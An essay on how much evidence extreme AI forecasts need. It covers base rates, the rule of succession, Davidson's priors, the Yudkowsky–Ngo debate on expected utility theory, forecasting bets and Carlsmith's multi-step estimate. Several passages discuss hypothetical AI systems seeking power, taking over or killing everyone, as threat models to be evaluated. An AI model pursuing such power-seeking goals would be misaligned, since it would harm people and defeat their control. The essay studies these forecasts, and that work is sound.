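Hume thought people could accept some claims outside their experience if the testimony was strong. He described an Indian prince who refused to believe in frost, and said the prince was right to demand such testimony, but that people who have never seen a Russian winter can't be sure what water does there. Frost went beyond the prince's experience without contradicting it. Most extreme predictions about technology are like this, since they describe conditions nobody has observed. A claim that a machine could create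 energy from nothing would contradict experience, and deserves far more suspicion.

### One claim in two reference classes

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky tried in 2021 to work out how much proof his claims needed. He defined transformative AI as AI that could automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He gave it a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. If it arrived, he saw at least a 50% chance that humans would soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happened, he saw at least a 50% chance that whatever replaced them could create a stable civilisation across the galaxy. Multiplying the three figures for this century (2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2) gives about 17%. He made these estimates before ChatGPT, and many forecasters now expect such AI much sooner.

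A sceptic can reply that Karnofsky was calling this the most important century in history, and only one century can be the most important. Humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on the definition of "human". If the future is about as long as the past, there will be 1,000 to 100,000 centuries in all, so the prior probability that this is the most important one is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. Raising that to 17% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200 to 20,000.

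An enthusiast can instead class the same prediction with past changes in economic growth. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, but over the whole of history growth has mostly accelerated. Karnofsky cites a study that extrapolated this acceleration and projected explosive growth, which he defines as more than 30% a year, between 2043 and 2065. Suppose the enthusiast trusts this extrapolation only enough to give the prediction a 20% chance at first, and both people then see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20.

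| Starting point | Prior | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One century in 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.02% |
| One century in 1,000 | 0.1% | 2% |
| Accelerating growth, partly trusted | 20% | 83% |

The gap exists partly because the two claims differ slightly. Economic growth could become explosive without making this the most important century. But people use both reference classes to judge the same AI forecasts, and no argument about AI itself will make them agree while their starting probabilities are this far apart.

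Neither class is satisfactory. Karnofsky objects to the first because this century is not a random draw. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and people built the first programmable computers less than a hundred years ago. He thinks such facts make a prior of about 1 in 1,000 reasonable even if civilisation lasts for billions of years. This seems right, but someone who raises the prior because computers are new can't then count their newness again as evidence for the claim.

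The growth class has a poor early record. The American historian Henry Adams extended the doubling of coal output into a general law of accelerating progress, and in 1909 he expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest (Fisher and Severini, *Making AI Inevitable*, 2025). Karnofsky himself warns against putting much weight on the newer extrapolation, because two centuries of steady growth may mean the old pattern has ended.

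A third class consists of people who say their own cause is hugely important, and most of them must be wrong. Karnofsky answers that readers should check whether his arguments are better than other people's. That is fair advice, but everyone in this class thinks their own arguments are better, so a reader convinced by such arguments should still keep some of the original doubt.

### Laplace's rule for a feat nobody has achieved

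The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. His answer, the rule of succession, also applies to something people have repeatedly failed to do. Assume that each year has the same unknown chance *p* of success, and that every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. Averaged over all those values, the chance of *n* failures in a row is

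∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1)

and the chance of *n* + *k* failures in a row is 1/(n + k + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that, after *n* failed years, the next *k* years bring no success either:

(n + 1)/(n + k + 1)

Historians usually date the field of AI from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so by 2026 researchers had gone 70 years without building AGI. Under Laplace's rule of succession, the chance of ten more years without it is 71/81, or 88%, which leaves about a 12% chance of success by 2036. The chance of success reaches 50% after another 71 years, about as long as the field had existed by 2026.

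The rule has serious faults. In 1956 it would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten, although ambitious projects almost never succeed so fast. Its estimates also depend on what counts as one attempt. Counting each month as an attempt, instead of each year, raises the ten-year chance to 99%. The rule also doesn't account for the possibility that a goal is impossible. After 300 years of failed perpetual motion machines, it would still give inventors a 3% chance of success in the next decade.

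### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, kept Laplace's method but replaced its wildly hopeful starting point. If the chance of success in the first year is 1/N, then after *n* failures the chance of none in the next *k* years is

(N + n − 1)/(N + n + k − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. If N is 300, Davidson's central value, the probability of success in the next ten years after 70 failures is only 10/379, or 2.6%.

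He chose N by looking at four reference classes. The last column shows the formula's result for each estimate, with the 64 failed years up to 2020 counted.

| Reference class | Chance in the first year | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/300, or 1/50 if optimistic | 4%, or 12% |
| Technology that transforms work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 8% |
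| Important technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Below 9% |
| Well-known mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6% |

Davidson considered the first class the most relevant. Its 11 successes took a median of 75 years. He had picked them because they succeeded, so he lowered his estimate. He had the best data for the mathematical conjectures but thought they resembled AGI the least.

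Counting attempts by year may also be misleading, because far more people work on AI now than in 1956. Davidson instead treated each 1% increase in total research effort as one attempt, and then did the same with the computation used for the largest AI system. Both were growing fast, so the years to 2036 would contain many attempts. His central estimate for 2036 rose from 4% to 8% when he counted by research effort, and to 15% when he counted by computation. He combined the three methods, reserved a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and arrived at 8% by 2036, about 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18% for 2036.

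Davidson's central estimate of the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2036, counting attempts in years from 1956, is 4%. Counting from 5000 BC, because people have arguably tried to automate their work since civilisation began, lowers the chance to about 0.2% if a Bronze Age year counts as much as a modern one. When Davidson weighted each year by technological progress, all the time before 1956 counted as only 139 modern years, and his central estimate fell only to 3%.

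These numbers are still judgements. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) stresses that the results depend very heavily on the subjective choice of reference classes. Davidson also assumed that every attempt has the same chance of success, and deliberately ignored how close researchers seemed to be. His method counts a year as the same kind of failure whether it produces a program that plays draughts or one that proves the Riemann hypothesis. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term estimates too high, because AI was then far from matching people. The evidence he left out now mostly suggests that they are too low.

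His most useful result is that the common argument from AI researchers' decades of failure is weak unless one expected quick success. With N at 300, 70 failures lower the chance for the next year only from 1/300 to 1/370.

Starting from Davidson's figures, Karnofsky needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 7 to justify a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2060, and about 8 to justify a two-thirds chance by 2100. That is a modest burden, and accepting it removes much of the "too wild" reaction to such forecasts. But Karnofsky acknowledged that he was co-chief executive of the organisation that published the report, so the report was not an independent check on his views. It also doesn't support the stronger claim that transformative AI is inevitable. Fisher and Severini argue that this claim carries a formidable burden of its own, because it requires a theory of where history must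 go.

### Whether anyone can put a number on AI extinction

Davidson was estimating when AGI might arrive, and AGI at least resembles other inventions. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can justify an estimate of the probability that AI will wipe out humanity. They consider three ways to persuade a sceptic of such an estimate.

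One way to estimate a claim's probability before hearing its arguments is to count similar cases. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as comparisons for AI, but we can't learn much from these about whether people will lose control of a superintelligent machine. Another way is to calculate the probability from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. No such model exists for AI risk, which depends on future inventions and on how people govern them.

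That leaves personal judgement. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less. Participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

A good record on other questions can't settle who is right, because ordinary scoring barely penalizes overstating the probability of rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1%. The second may overstate some risks ten-thousandfold, yet has an average Brier score only about a third of a millionth of a point worse. They calculate that if the two answered different questions, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure of the better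 forecaster coming out ahead. If they answered the same questions, about 80,000 would be enough, which is still far more than anyone could answer on comparable subjects.

They also suspect that the estimates are too high, since people who worry about AI are more likely to study it or take up forecasting. Their political objection is that a government should be able to give reasons for restricting what people may do, and a forecaster's estimate of 10% is not a reason. They don't object to companies or individuals using such forecasts for their own decisions.

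One good answer is that the same argument undermines very low estimates. Without a reference class, theory or tested skill, nobody can justify 0.01% either. Suppose a sceptic admits a 10% chance that future evidence will justify a 5% estimate of the risk. The sceptic's estimate today must then be at least 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5%, because a present probability has to equal the average of the probabilities one expects to hold later. Few people who call the danger negligible would be more than 90% sure that no such evidence will appear.

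Another answer is that precedents can be more or less close, as Narayanan and Kapoor accept, and Davidson drew a usable range from four weak comparisons. But he estimated the arrival of AGI, not what it would do, so this answers only part of their argument. Their objection still seems right for predictions about what AGI would do, and it is supported by the tournament's finding that accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk.

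A rough number can still be useful without any of the three justifications, as Fermi's 10% for a nuclear chain reaction was to Rabi.

### Confidence that something is far off

Muehlhauser argues in *Overconfident Pessimism* that nobody can claim ignorance of the future and also be sure a technology is more than fifty years away. Davidson's formula makes this argument more precise. After 70 years of failure, someone who is 99% sure that AGI will not arrive in the next fifty years must have started with a first-year chance of about 1 in 4,900 or less. A starting chance that low is a strong belief about how hard the problem is, and it can't come from ignorance.

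Muehlhauser suspects that people miss the contradiction because "this won't happen soon" sounds like proper scientific doubt, while "this will happen soon" sounds like enthusiasm. A commenter adds that scientists lose little prestige when their negative predictions fail. One remedy is to imagine that it is twenty years from now, the technology exists, and someone asks how it happened. Another is to estimate the earliest and latest plausible dates separately. In one experiment, separate estimates of the two ends raised the share of 80% confidence ranges that contained the true answer from 30–40% to nearly 60%.

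Confident pessimism is sometimes justified. Mathematicians have proved that nobody can square the circle with ruler and compass, and engineers know that no practical engine comes near the speed of light. Another commenter suggested a weaker sign, that a problem is probably far from solved if easier problems of the same kind also look hopeless. The commenter's example was the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians had not even proved the Lindelöf hypothesis, which follows from it. Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 anyway, so this sign justifies doubt but not near-certainty.

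Cotra has pointed out that being humble about the future means spreading probability over more years, including the next few. But extraordinary predictions about the next few years have a bad record, which is a reason to put less probability on those years. A reasonable compromise is to widen the range in both directions, but more towards later dates, since an invention can't arrive earlier than now but can be delayed for centuries.

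The case for such "broad timelines" rests partly on how much well-informed people disagree and partly on how unsure each of them is. Even Kokotajlo, who is famous for expecting AI soon, was very unsure in early 2026. He thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top human experts at nearly every intellectual task, but gave only a 27% chance that it would happen by then. His median was 2030 and his 80% range ran from 2027 to after 2050, so anyone who hears only "2028" or "2030" will badly misunderstand his forecast.

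A wide range of possible dates also affects plans. A book that needs five years to have any influence keeps 80% of its expected value if there is a one-in-five chance that AI transforms the world before then. Some people who accept a wide range still prefer to focus on the early dates, because the world would be less prepared and each person's work might matter more. This is a reason to give early dates extra attention, but not to think they are more likely.

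### When a small probability is enough

How likely a claim is and whether to act on it are separate questions. In the simplest case, a precaution is worth taking if

chance of the disaster × share of that chance removed × loss > cost

A precaution that would halve the chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion is worth up to $5 billion if the disaster has a 1% chance of happening, and up to $5 million if it has a 0.001% chance. Someone can therefore think a prediction is almost certainly false and still spend money because of it, as Szilard's colleagues could have done by funding his £2,000 survey of the elements.

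This reasoning becomes unreliable when the probability is tiny and the stakes are unlimited, because an advocate could justify any expense by describing a large enough disaster. A precaution can also backfire, and if its chance of helping is one in a billion, nobody can be confident that its chance of doing harm is smaller. Higher stakes can justify acting on a lower probability, but there still has to be an argument that the danger is real.

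How good the estimate must be also depends on how large a burden the precaution imposes and who bears it. For fairly little money, governments can fund tests of new AI models and ask companies to report accidents. Both measures would also help with lesser dangers, so they could be worthwhile whether the risk of extinction is 0.4% or 3%. A ban on releasing open models would heavily burden people who may reasonably reject the forecast, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right to demand more than someone's best guess to justify a policy like that.

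## How far a general theory can support a confident prediction

Some forecasters are nearly certain about unprecedented events because they trust a theory. Arrhenius, for example, could use the conservation of energy to predict warming before anyone had measured it. Eliezer Yudkowsky believes a theory of goal-directed behaviour supports a far more extreme prediction, that AI much smarter than people will almost certainly kill everyone unless researchers first solve problems they are nowhere near solving. No past cases exist to check this prediction against, so its reliability depends on how far the theory can be trusted in conditions nobody has seen.

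Yudkowsky debated this with Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, in a long typed conversation in September 2021. Ngo also took the danger seriously but doubted that the theory could justify so much confidence.

### The theory in dispute

Expected utility theory describes how to choose between actions with uncertain results. For each action, multiply the value of every possible outcome (u) by its probability (p), add up the results, and choose the action with the highest total:

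expected utility = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

Someone whose choices don't fit the theory can lose money and gain nothing. Suppose a man prefers coffee to juice, juice to tea and tea to coffee, and will pay a penny for any swap he likes. If he starts with tea, a trader can sell him juice, then coffee, then tea again, which leaves him with the drink he started with and three pennies less.

Yudkowsky infers that an AI trained until it solves hard new problems will end up weighing outcomes and probabilities roughly as the theory describes, because other ways of choosing waste effort. The AI doesn't need to know the theory to do this, and neither do people. He also expects the pattern to hold far outside the conditions that produced it because it is so simple, much as people whom evolution shaped to survive on the savanna were able to go to the Moon.

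Ngo began with a prediction Yudkowsky had defended for years, that AI would improve rapidly by redesigning itself. The large gains of the 2010s came mostly from training neural networks with much more computing power instead. Ngo took this as a sign that even powerful abstractions apply less well to the details of the real world. Yudkowsky thought his reasoning about self-improvement was still sound, but said he had overlooked a more boring way for AI to advance quickly.

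Ngo replied that the argument had a hidden premise, that nothing else would make self-improvement much less relevant. With that premise included, the argument was incorrect. Yudkowsky agreed. This is probably the most useful exchange in the conversation, because almost every forecast based on a theory has a similar hidden premise. Szilard, for instance, was right about how a chain reaction works, but he couldn't tell from that which element would sustain one.

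### Asking for advance predictions

Ngo then asked what the theory had successfully predicted in advance. He accepted that the theory might be deep and fundamental, but thought such theories usually explain things nobody had expected them to. In 1846, astronomers found Neptune within about a degree of where calculations based on Newton's theory of gravity had put it.

Yudkowsky answered that a very general theory seldom has successes like that, because people have usually already noticed its consequences. Evolutionary psychology predicts that people will enjoy sex. This is unsurprising, but if the theory were false, people might just as easily have evolved to love rolling down hills. Expected utility theory similarly predicts that people want some things more than others, and that they will look for another way to make money if a new regulation blocks one.

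Ngo agreed that fitting known facts counts for something, but said people easily overestimate how strongly those facts support an elegant theory. He said advance predictions are almost the only reliable protection against this. Yudkowsky's examples, such as people wanting some things more than others, illustrate the problem. A theory in which people mostly follow habits and copy their neighbours would also allow for this, so the observation barely favours one theory over the other.

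Yudkowsky made two good replies. The first was that we know of only two processes that solve problems of nearly every kind, natural selection and human thought, and people had studied both before anyone tried to forecast AI. Someone who won't draw conclusions from them will still have expectations about AI, and will base them on some other theory without examining it. The second was that critics demanded advance predictions selectively. Paul Christiano had argued in an essay that AI would transform the economy gradually. Yudkowsky said Christiano had to explain away even the known history of human evolution, but doubted that Ngo had held this against the essay.

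These replies show that Ngo's standard would rule out nearly every theory about advanced AI. But if all the theories are poorly tested, everyone should be less confident, including Yudkowsky. He partly accepted this. He said that if the question were about thermodynamics, he could end the debate by saying that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine. He compared his actual position to that of someone lost in a forest, who has to guess which way is north and shouldn't be as sure as someone with a map.

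People can now also check a few of the forecasts in the conversation. Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised by online companions that held impressively humanlike conversations, and these now exist. He expected economic output to stay on its earlier trend until AI ended the world, and so far it roughly has. He expected AI to kill everyone before self-driving cars were commercialised, though he later changed this to a very tentative guess. Companies now sell rides in driverless cars in several cities. None of these forecasts depended much on expected utility theory, so they are weak evidence for or against it.

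### Whether the theory applies

Readers of the conversation tried to work out when a theory deserves trust in unfamiliar conditions. One of them brought up thermodynamics, which limits the share of heat that any heat engine can turn into work to

1 − T(cold)/T(hot)

where the temperatures are in kelvin. An engine working between 600 K and 300 K can therefore convert at most half. The reader said that if someone demonstrated an engine that seemed to beat the limit, he would look for a hidden source of energy before he doubted the theory. Another explained why this is reasonable. The conservation of energy follows from a deeper fact, that the laws of physics don't change over time, so anyone who gives it up has to give up much else as well.

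The theory of evolution supports some predictions more firmly than others. If organisms inherit differences that affect how many offspring they leave, it follows almost logically that the favourable differences will spread. But whether songs, companies or religions meet those conditions is a factual question. Ngo thought calling cultural change "evolution" was closer to an evocative metaphor than to a truth anyone could rely on in very new circumstances.

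Yudkowsky also distinguished tools for reasoning, such as probability theory and calculus, from claims about the world, such as Newton's law of gravity. He said the sensible question is how we know that a particular thing behaves as the mathematics describes, and that it would be silly to require the discovery of a planet as proof of calculus.

Ngo replied that people first need to know whether the abstraction is clear enough to predict anything outside textbook problems. Being asked how expected utility theory might be wrong about AI felt to him like being asked how fluid dynamics is wrong about the economy, because people describe money as flowing and markets as turbulent. He admitted that the comparison was exaggerated, but he wanted evidence that Yudkowsky had more than a metaphor.

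The mathematics of expected utility isn't in doubt, but it provides little basis on its own for predicting how an AI will behave. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, points out that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that only twitches is perfectly rational if it values only twitching. Yudkowsky's prediction of catastrophe also depends on training producing AI systems that care about the state of the world, want something people don't, and pursue it effectively. These claims about training need separate evidence.

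One reader thought critics should have to name a specific difference between AI and the cases where the theory works. Ngo objected that other people have grand theories linking AI to capitalism, symbolic logic or ethics, and that this rule would require everyone to accept each of them until someone refuted it. He didn't object to Yudkowsky trusting his own intuitions, but he thought people who don't share those intuitions, and don't have time to acquire them, need some other sign that the intuitions are accurate. That seems right, since someone can have an excellent world model and still give other people no good reason to rely on it.

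### Wentworth's bacteria

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, sided mostly with Yudkowsky. He said that theories which work in many new situations share a pattern that people can learn to recognise, and that someone who hasn't learned it sees only a collection of narrow theories. He couldn't explain the pattern quickly, but he suggested studying physics and economics and looking for unfamiliar uses of their ideas.

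The claim that some people can tell early which theories will last would be more convincing if someone tested it, for example by having them sort unfamiliar theories before the outcomes are known. Wentworth did give a nontrivial prediction of expected utility theory when a reader asked for one, but he said he had seen no results relevant to it.

Wentworth's prediction concerned bacteria, which can often turn chemical A into chemical B and also B back into A. Doing both at once would waste energy, so a bacterium should suppress one of the reactions, depending on which chemical is plentiful. Wentworth generalised this to a cell's whole metabolism. He predicted that, at any time, it should be possible to assign a value to every chemical, including the ones that carry energy, so that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. Suppose that A is worth 5,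 B is worth 3, and each reaction uses energy worth 1. Turning B into A uses ingredients worth 4, including the energy, to make a product worth 5, so the cell should allow it, but turning A into B uses ingredients worth 6 to make a product worth 3, so the cell should suppress it.

Wentworth added that if the prediction failed, biologists would probably find that the apparent waste served some purpose they hadn't understood. A reader objected that this protected the theory from refutation. Wentworth answered that this was a prediction too, and that if biologists investigated the anomaly and found no such purpose, it would be strong evidence against the theory.

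When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it rather than reject Newton's theory of gravity, and they found Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, Urbain Le Verrier, whose calculations had led to Neptune, proposed another unseen planet. Nobody found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's path with a new theory of gravity. So it is reasonable to defend a theory by proposing a hidden cause, as long as people then look for the cause and count a failure to find it against the theory.

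Biologists already know of cells that run opposing reactions at the same time. They usually explain this as a way to produce heat or respond faster, which is the kind of exception Wentworth allowed for. Even complete success with bacteria would be weak evidence about AI, because evolution has selected against waste in bacteria for billions of years. Ngo was asking whether a few months of training has a similar effect on a neural network.

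### An offer to bet

Christiano tried to settle part of the disagreement by offering to bet Yudkowsky on any topic in AI, science or technology that Yudkowsky chose. Yudkowsky had said that events kept surprising people who expected gradual change. Christiano thought that if this was right, Yudkowsky should be able to win bets about ordinary developments well before any catastrophe.

Yudkowsky doubted that he and Christiano disagreed enough about the near future to bet on it. He said they would both extend current trends for the next few years, because he expected mostly business as usual until the world suddenly began to end. He also cared less than Christiano about the quantities that are easiest to bet on, such as investment and revenue. He suggested that Christiano publish his forecasts for the next five years. Christiano answered that his view did have near-term implications, and that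 if Yudkowsky's had none, this was an important difference.

Other readers defended Yudkowsky's reluctance. Language models' error in predicting text had fallen smoothly, but hardly anyone had used that trend to predict when the models would gain particular abilities. A forecaster can therefore be right about every trend and still miss the abilities that matter. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts of gradual change, but it doesn't support any particular forecast of sudden change.

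Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually found a question they disagreed on, whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Christiano began at about 1% for 2024, then looked at past problems and medal thresholds and settled on 8% by 2025. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) also gave a 4% chance that AI would solve the contest's hardest problem.

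In July 2025 OpenAI announced that a model had reached gold-medal level on the International Math Olympiad under the contest's rules, without tools or the internet (quoted in Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). The model solved five of the six problems but not the hardest, so Christiano's 4% forecast held up. Yudkowsky had given a gold medal twice the probability that Christiano had. This result doubles the odds in favour of Yudkowsky's view of AI progress, so someone who gave each view a 50% chance beforehand should now give Yudkowsky's 67%.

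Small differences in probability take many questions to settle. Christiano calculated what would happen if one forecaster gave 4% to each of eight events, another gave 12%, and none of them occurred. The odds in favour of the first forecaster would rise by

(0.96/0.88)⁸ ≈ 2

or about as much as the single medal did for Yudkowsky. The medal also hardly tested the theory the two sides had been debating. Yudkowsky's 16% came from a sense that computer mathematics had room to improve quickly, and someone could share that sense while expecting AI to be easy to control.

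### Garfinkel's six examples

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, examined Yudkowsky's record rather than the theory, listing six examples. He argued that people shouldn't give Yudkowsky's estimates more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. Most of the replies in the table come from Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong.

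| Garfinkel's example | Reply |
|---|---|
| In 1999 Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology by 2010, with human extinction as the default result | He was about 20 and has disowned his writing from that time |
| In 2001 he expected his small team to build AI that surpassed people between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | He called this only a guess |
| In 2008 he expected a few programmers with little computing power to set off a sudden takeoff | A sudden takeoff is still possible |
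| By the early 2010s he put the risk of doom at around 50%, on arguments with important gaps | The basic argument was sound, and 50% may have been too low |
| In 2016 he based the case for AI risk on the mathematics of coherent choice | He never said that the mathematics was enough by itself |
| He has not publicly taken account of this record | He has disowned the early predictions and still believes the later ones |

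Garfinkel warned that the examples were cherry-picked, that a fuller review would make Yudkowsky look better, and that there was about a 50% chance something in the post would need correcting. A cherry-picked list, like a collection of famous wrong quotations, can't show how often someone is wrong. Only the first two predictions had clearly failed, and both were more than twenty years old. Habryka compared citing them to digging up a high-school essay.

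The comparison with students is too generous. As Garfinkel replied, few students start an organisation and spend years acting on the belief that a new technology is about to kill everyone. A disowned prediction is also still part of a person's record, though it is a good sign if they learned from it.

The 2008 example comes from a debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Garfinkel thinks Hanson's emphasis on computing power and data has held up better, since both turned out to be central to AI. But Hanson also praised Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand, which now looks like a dead end. Neither debater foresaw how modern AI would work.

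Ngo thought the post set the wrong standard, because Yudkowsky had worked out many of the arguments about AI risk years before others took them seriously, and people with better track records have often never made a bold claim. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was unusually original but answered that the first person to take an idea seriously isn't always the best judge of whether it is true. Someone may be early because they are too confident, which fits Denrell and Fang's finding about people who correctly predict extreme events.

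They also disagreed about how much the exact probability matters. Ngo said that cutting a 90% estimate to 45% would rarely change which AI research deserves funding. Shah replied that the estimate can matter enormously when people choose between causes. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, preventing a deadly pandemic helps in only one possible future in 10,000. If the chance is 50%, it helps in half of them, which makes the work 5,000 times as valuable. Ngo's point holds for ordinary overconfidence, but when an estimate is close to 100%, lowering it slightly can multiply the chance of survival many times.

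After the discussion, Garfinkel wrote that a second version should either defend the claim about deference properly or drop it, explain how the examples were chosen, and perhaps leave out the one about coherent choice. But Garfinkel still thought Yudkowsky had a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. The two early failures support this, though they are stronger evidence about Yudkowsky at 20 than about Yudkowsky now.

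Yudkowsky later argued that moderates had done worse. He singled out Cotra's 2020 estimate, which put the median date for transformative AI around 2050, and the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's 5% estimate of the risk from AI. In his view, people in their circle held such opinions because they sounded reasonable, which has no bearing on whether they are true. Cotra had underestimated progress, but she still gave about a 25% chance of transformative AI by 2040. In 2021, Yudkowsky himself had declined to name a year, saying only that his median seemed to fall well before 2050. If his median was 2040, he gave a 50% chance by that date, twice Cotra's figure.

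He also called the moderates' mistakes obviously foolish in retrospect. One critic answered that calling an error obvious once the outcome is known adds no evidence. A defender compared the error to a mistake in a mathematical proof, which a careful reader could have found before anyone found a counterexample. The comparison is partly fair, since Hobbhahn found a flaw in Cotra's method just by examining it. But while the moderates' slow timelines are evidence against their forecasts of AI progress, they don't make extinction nearly certain.

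### Allowing for a wrong model

A forecaster can allow for the possibility that the theory is wrong, or that it doesn't apply, with a short calculation. Let X be the prediction and M the claim that the model is right for this case. Then

P(X) = P(X|M)P(M) + P(X|not M)P(not M)

where P(X|M) is the probability of X if the model is right. Suppose someone is 98% sure of a prediction within a model, trusts the model at 60%, and would give the prediction 10% if the model were wrong. The overall probability is

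0.98 × 0.6 + 0.10 × 0.4 = 0.628

or about 63%. Improving the argument inside the model barely helps, since even complete certainty there would raise the total only to 64%. To reach 95% overall, the forecaster would need to trust the model at about 97%.

People most often forget to account for the probability that the prediction is true if the model is wrong. If it were 50% instead of 10%, the total would be 79%. Christiano made this point about quantum mechanics. Yudkowsky had compared his confidence in the many-worlds interpretation, which says that every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality, to confidence that the Earth goes round the Sun. Christiano thought many-worlds was probably right but rejected the comparison. If physicists are deeply mistaken about the laws of nature, the other branches might not exist, but the Earth still goes round the Sun, because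 people have observed it in so many ways.

Yudkowsky allowed that he could be wrong about AI. He said people should prepare for a "miracle", meaning a favourable development his model didn't lead him to expect. When Ngo asked how likely it was that one would save humanity, he said less than 10%, partly because people were so badly prepared to make use of one. He also warned against assuming that any surprise would be helpful. He was right, because an error in his model could make AI more dangerous than he thinks, or dangerous in some other way.

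Even so, a less than 10% chance that things go well is a very low estimate to base on a rough guess. It requires either great confidence in Yudkowsky's theory or a belief that things would probably go badly even if the theory were wrong. The theory can't support the second belief, because that belief is about what happens when the theory fails.

Drexler's exploratory engineering avoids some of this difficulty because it aims only to show what is possible. Predicting what will happen also requires ruling out the alternatives.

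### Chains of necessary steps

Someone using a model can also be right about each step and still be too confident in the conclusion. If each step has an 80% chance given the ones before it, four steps have a 41% chance of all happening, as with the clothes-knitting machine, and five have a 33% chance. In 2021, Carlsmith multiplied probabilities this way to estimate the chance that AI seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He gave six steps probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%.

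Yudkowsky calls this way of estimating, in which the probabilities of successive steps are multiplied together, the "multiple stage fallacy". The multiplication is valid only if each probability is estimated on the assumption that all the earlier steps have happened, and people find this hard to imagine. Someone who learned that the first three steps had happened would know that the world is more dangerous than they had thought, and should often raise their probabilities for the later steps considerably.

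Steps with a common cause show how large the effect can be. Suppose there is a 75% chance that conditions favour the prediction, in which case each of five steps has a 95% chance. Otherwise, each has a 35% chance. Someone who considers any step separately will correctly give it 80%, since 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.80. But the chance of all five is

0.75 × 0.95⁵ + 0.25 × 0.35⁵ ≈ 0.58

or 58% instead of 33%.

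Some steps may also be unnecessary. Carlsmith gave an 80% chance that there would be strong incentives to build one particular kind of AI, which plans ahead and understands how to gain power. Yudkowsky misdescribed this as the chance that anyone would try to build AI agents. A reader corrected him but agreed that the report had a problem with its stages, because AI could take over even if those incentives were weak. If three independent routes each have a 33% chance of leading to the same outcome, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%.

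Advocates of an extreme prediction can misuse the argument that there are several routes to an outcome by listing more and more of them, just as sceptics can always add more steps. Multiplying probabilities can also undermine confident optimism. If avoiding a catastrophe requires five separate precautions to work, and each has an 80% chance given the others, the chance of safety is 33%. It helps to calculate both the probability of the steps a disaster needs and the probability of the steps needed to prevent it. If the two don't add up to about 100%, at least one of the lists is wrong. By May 2022, Carlsmith had revised his own estimate to above 10%.
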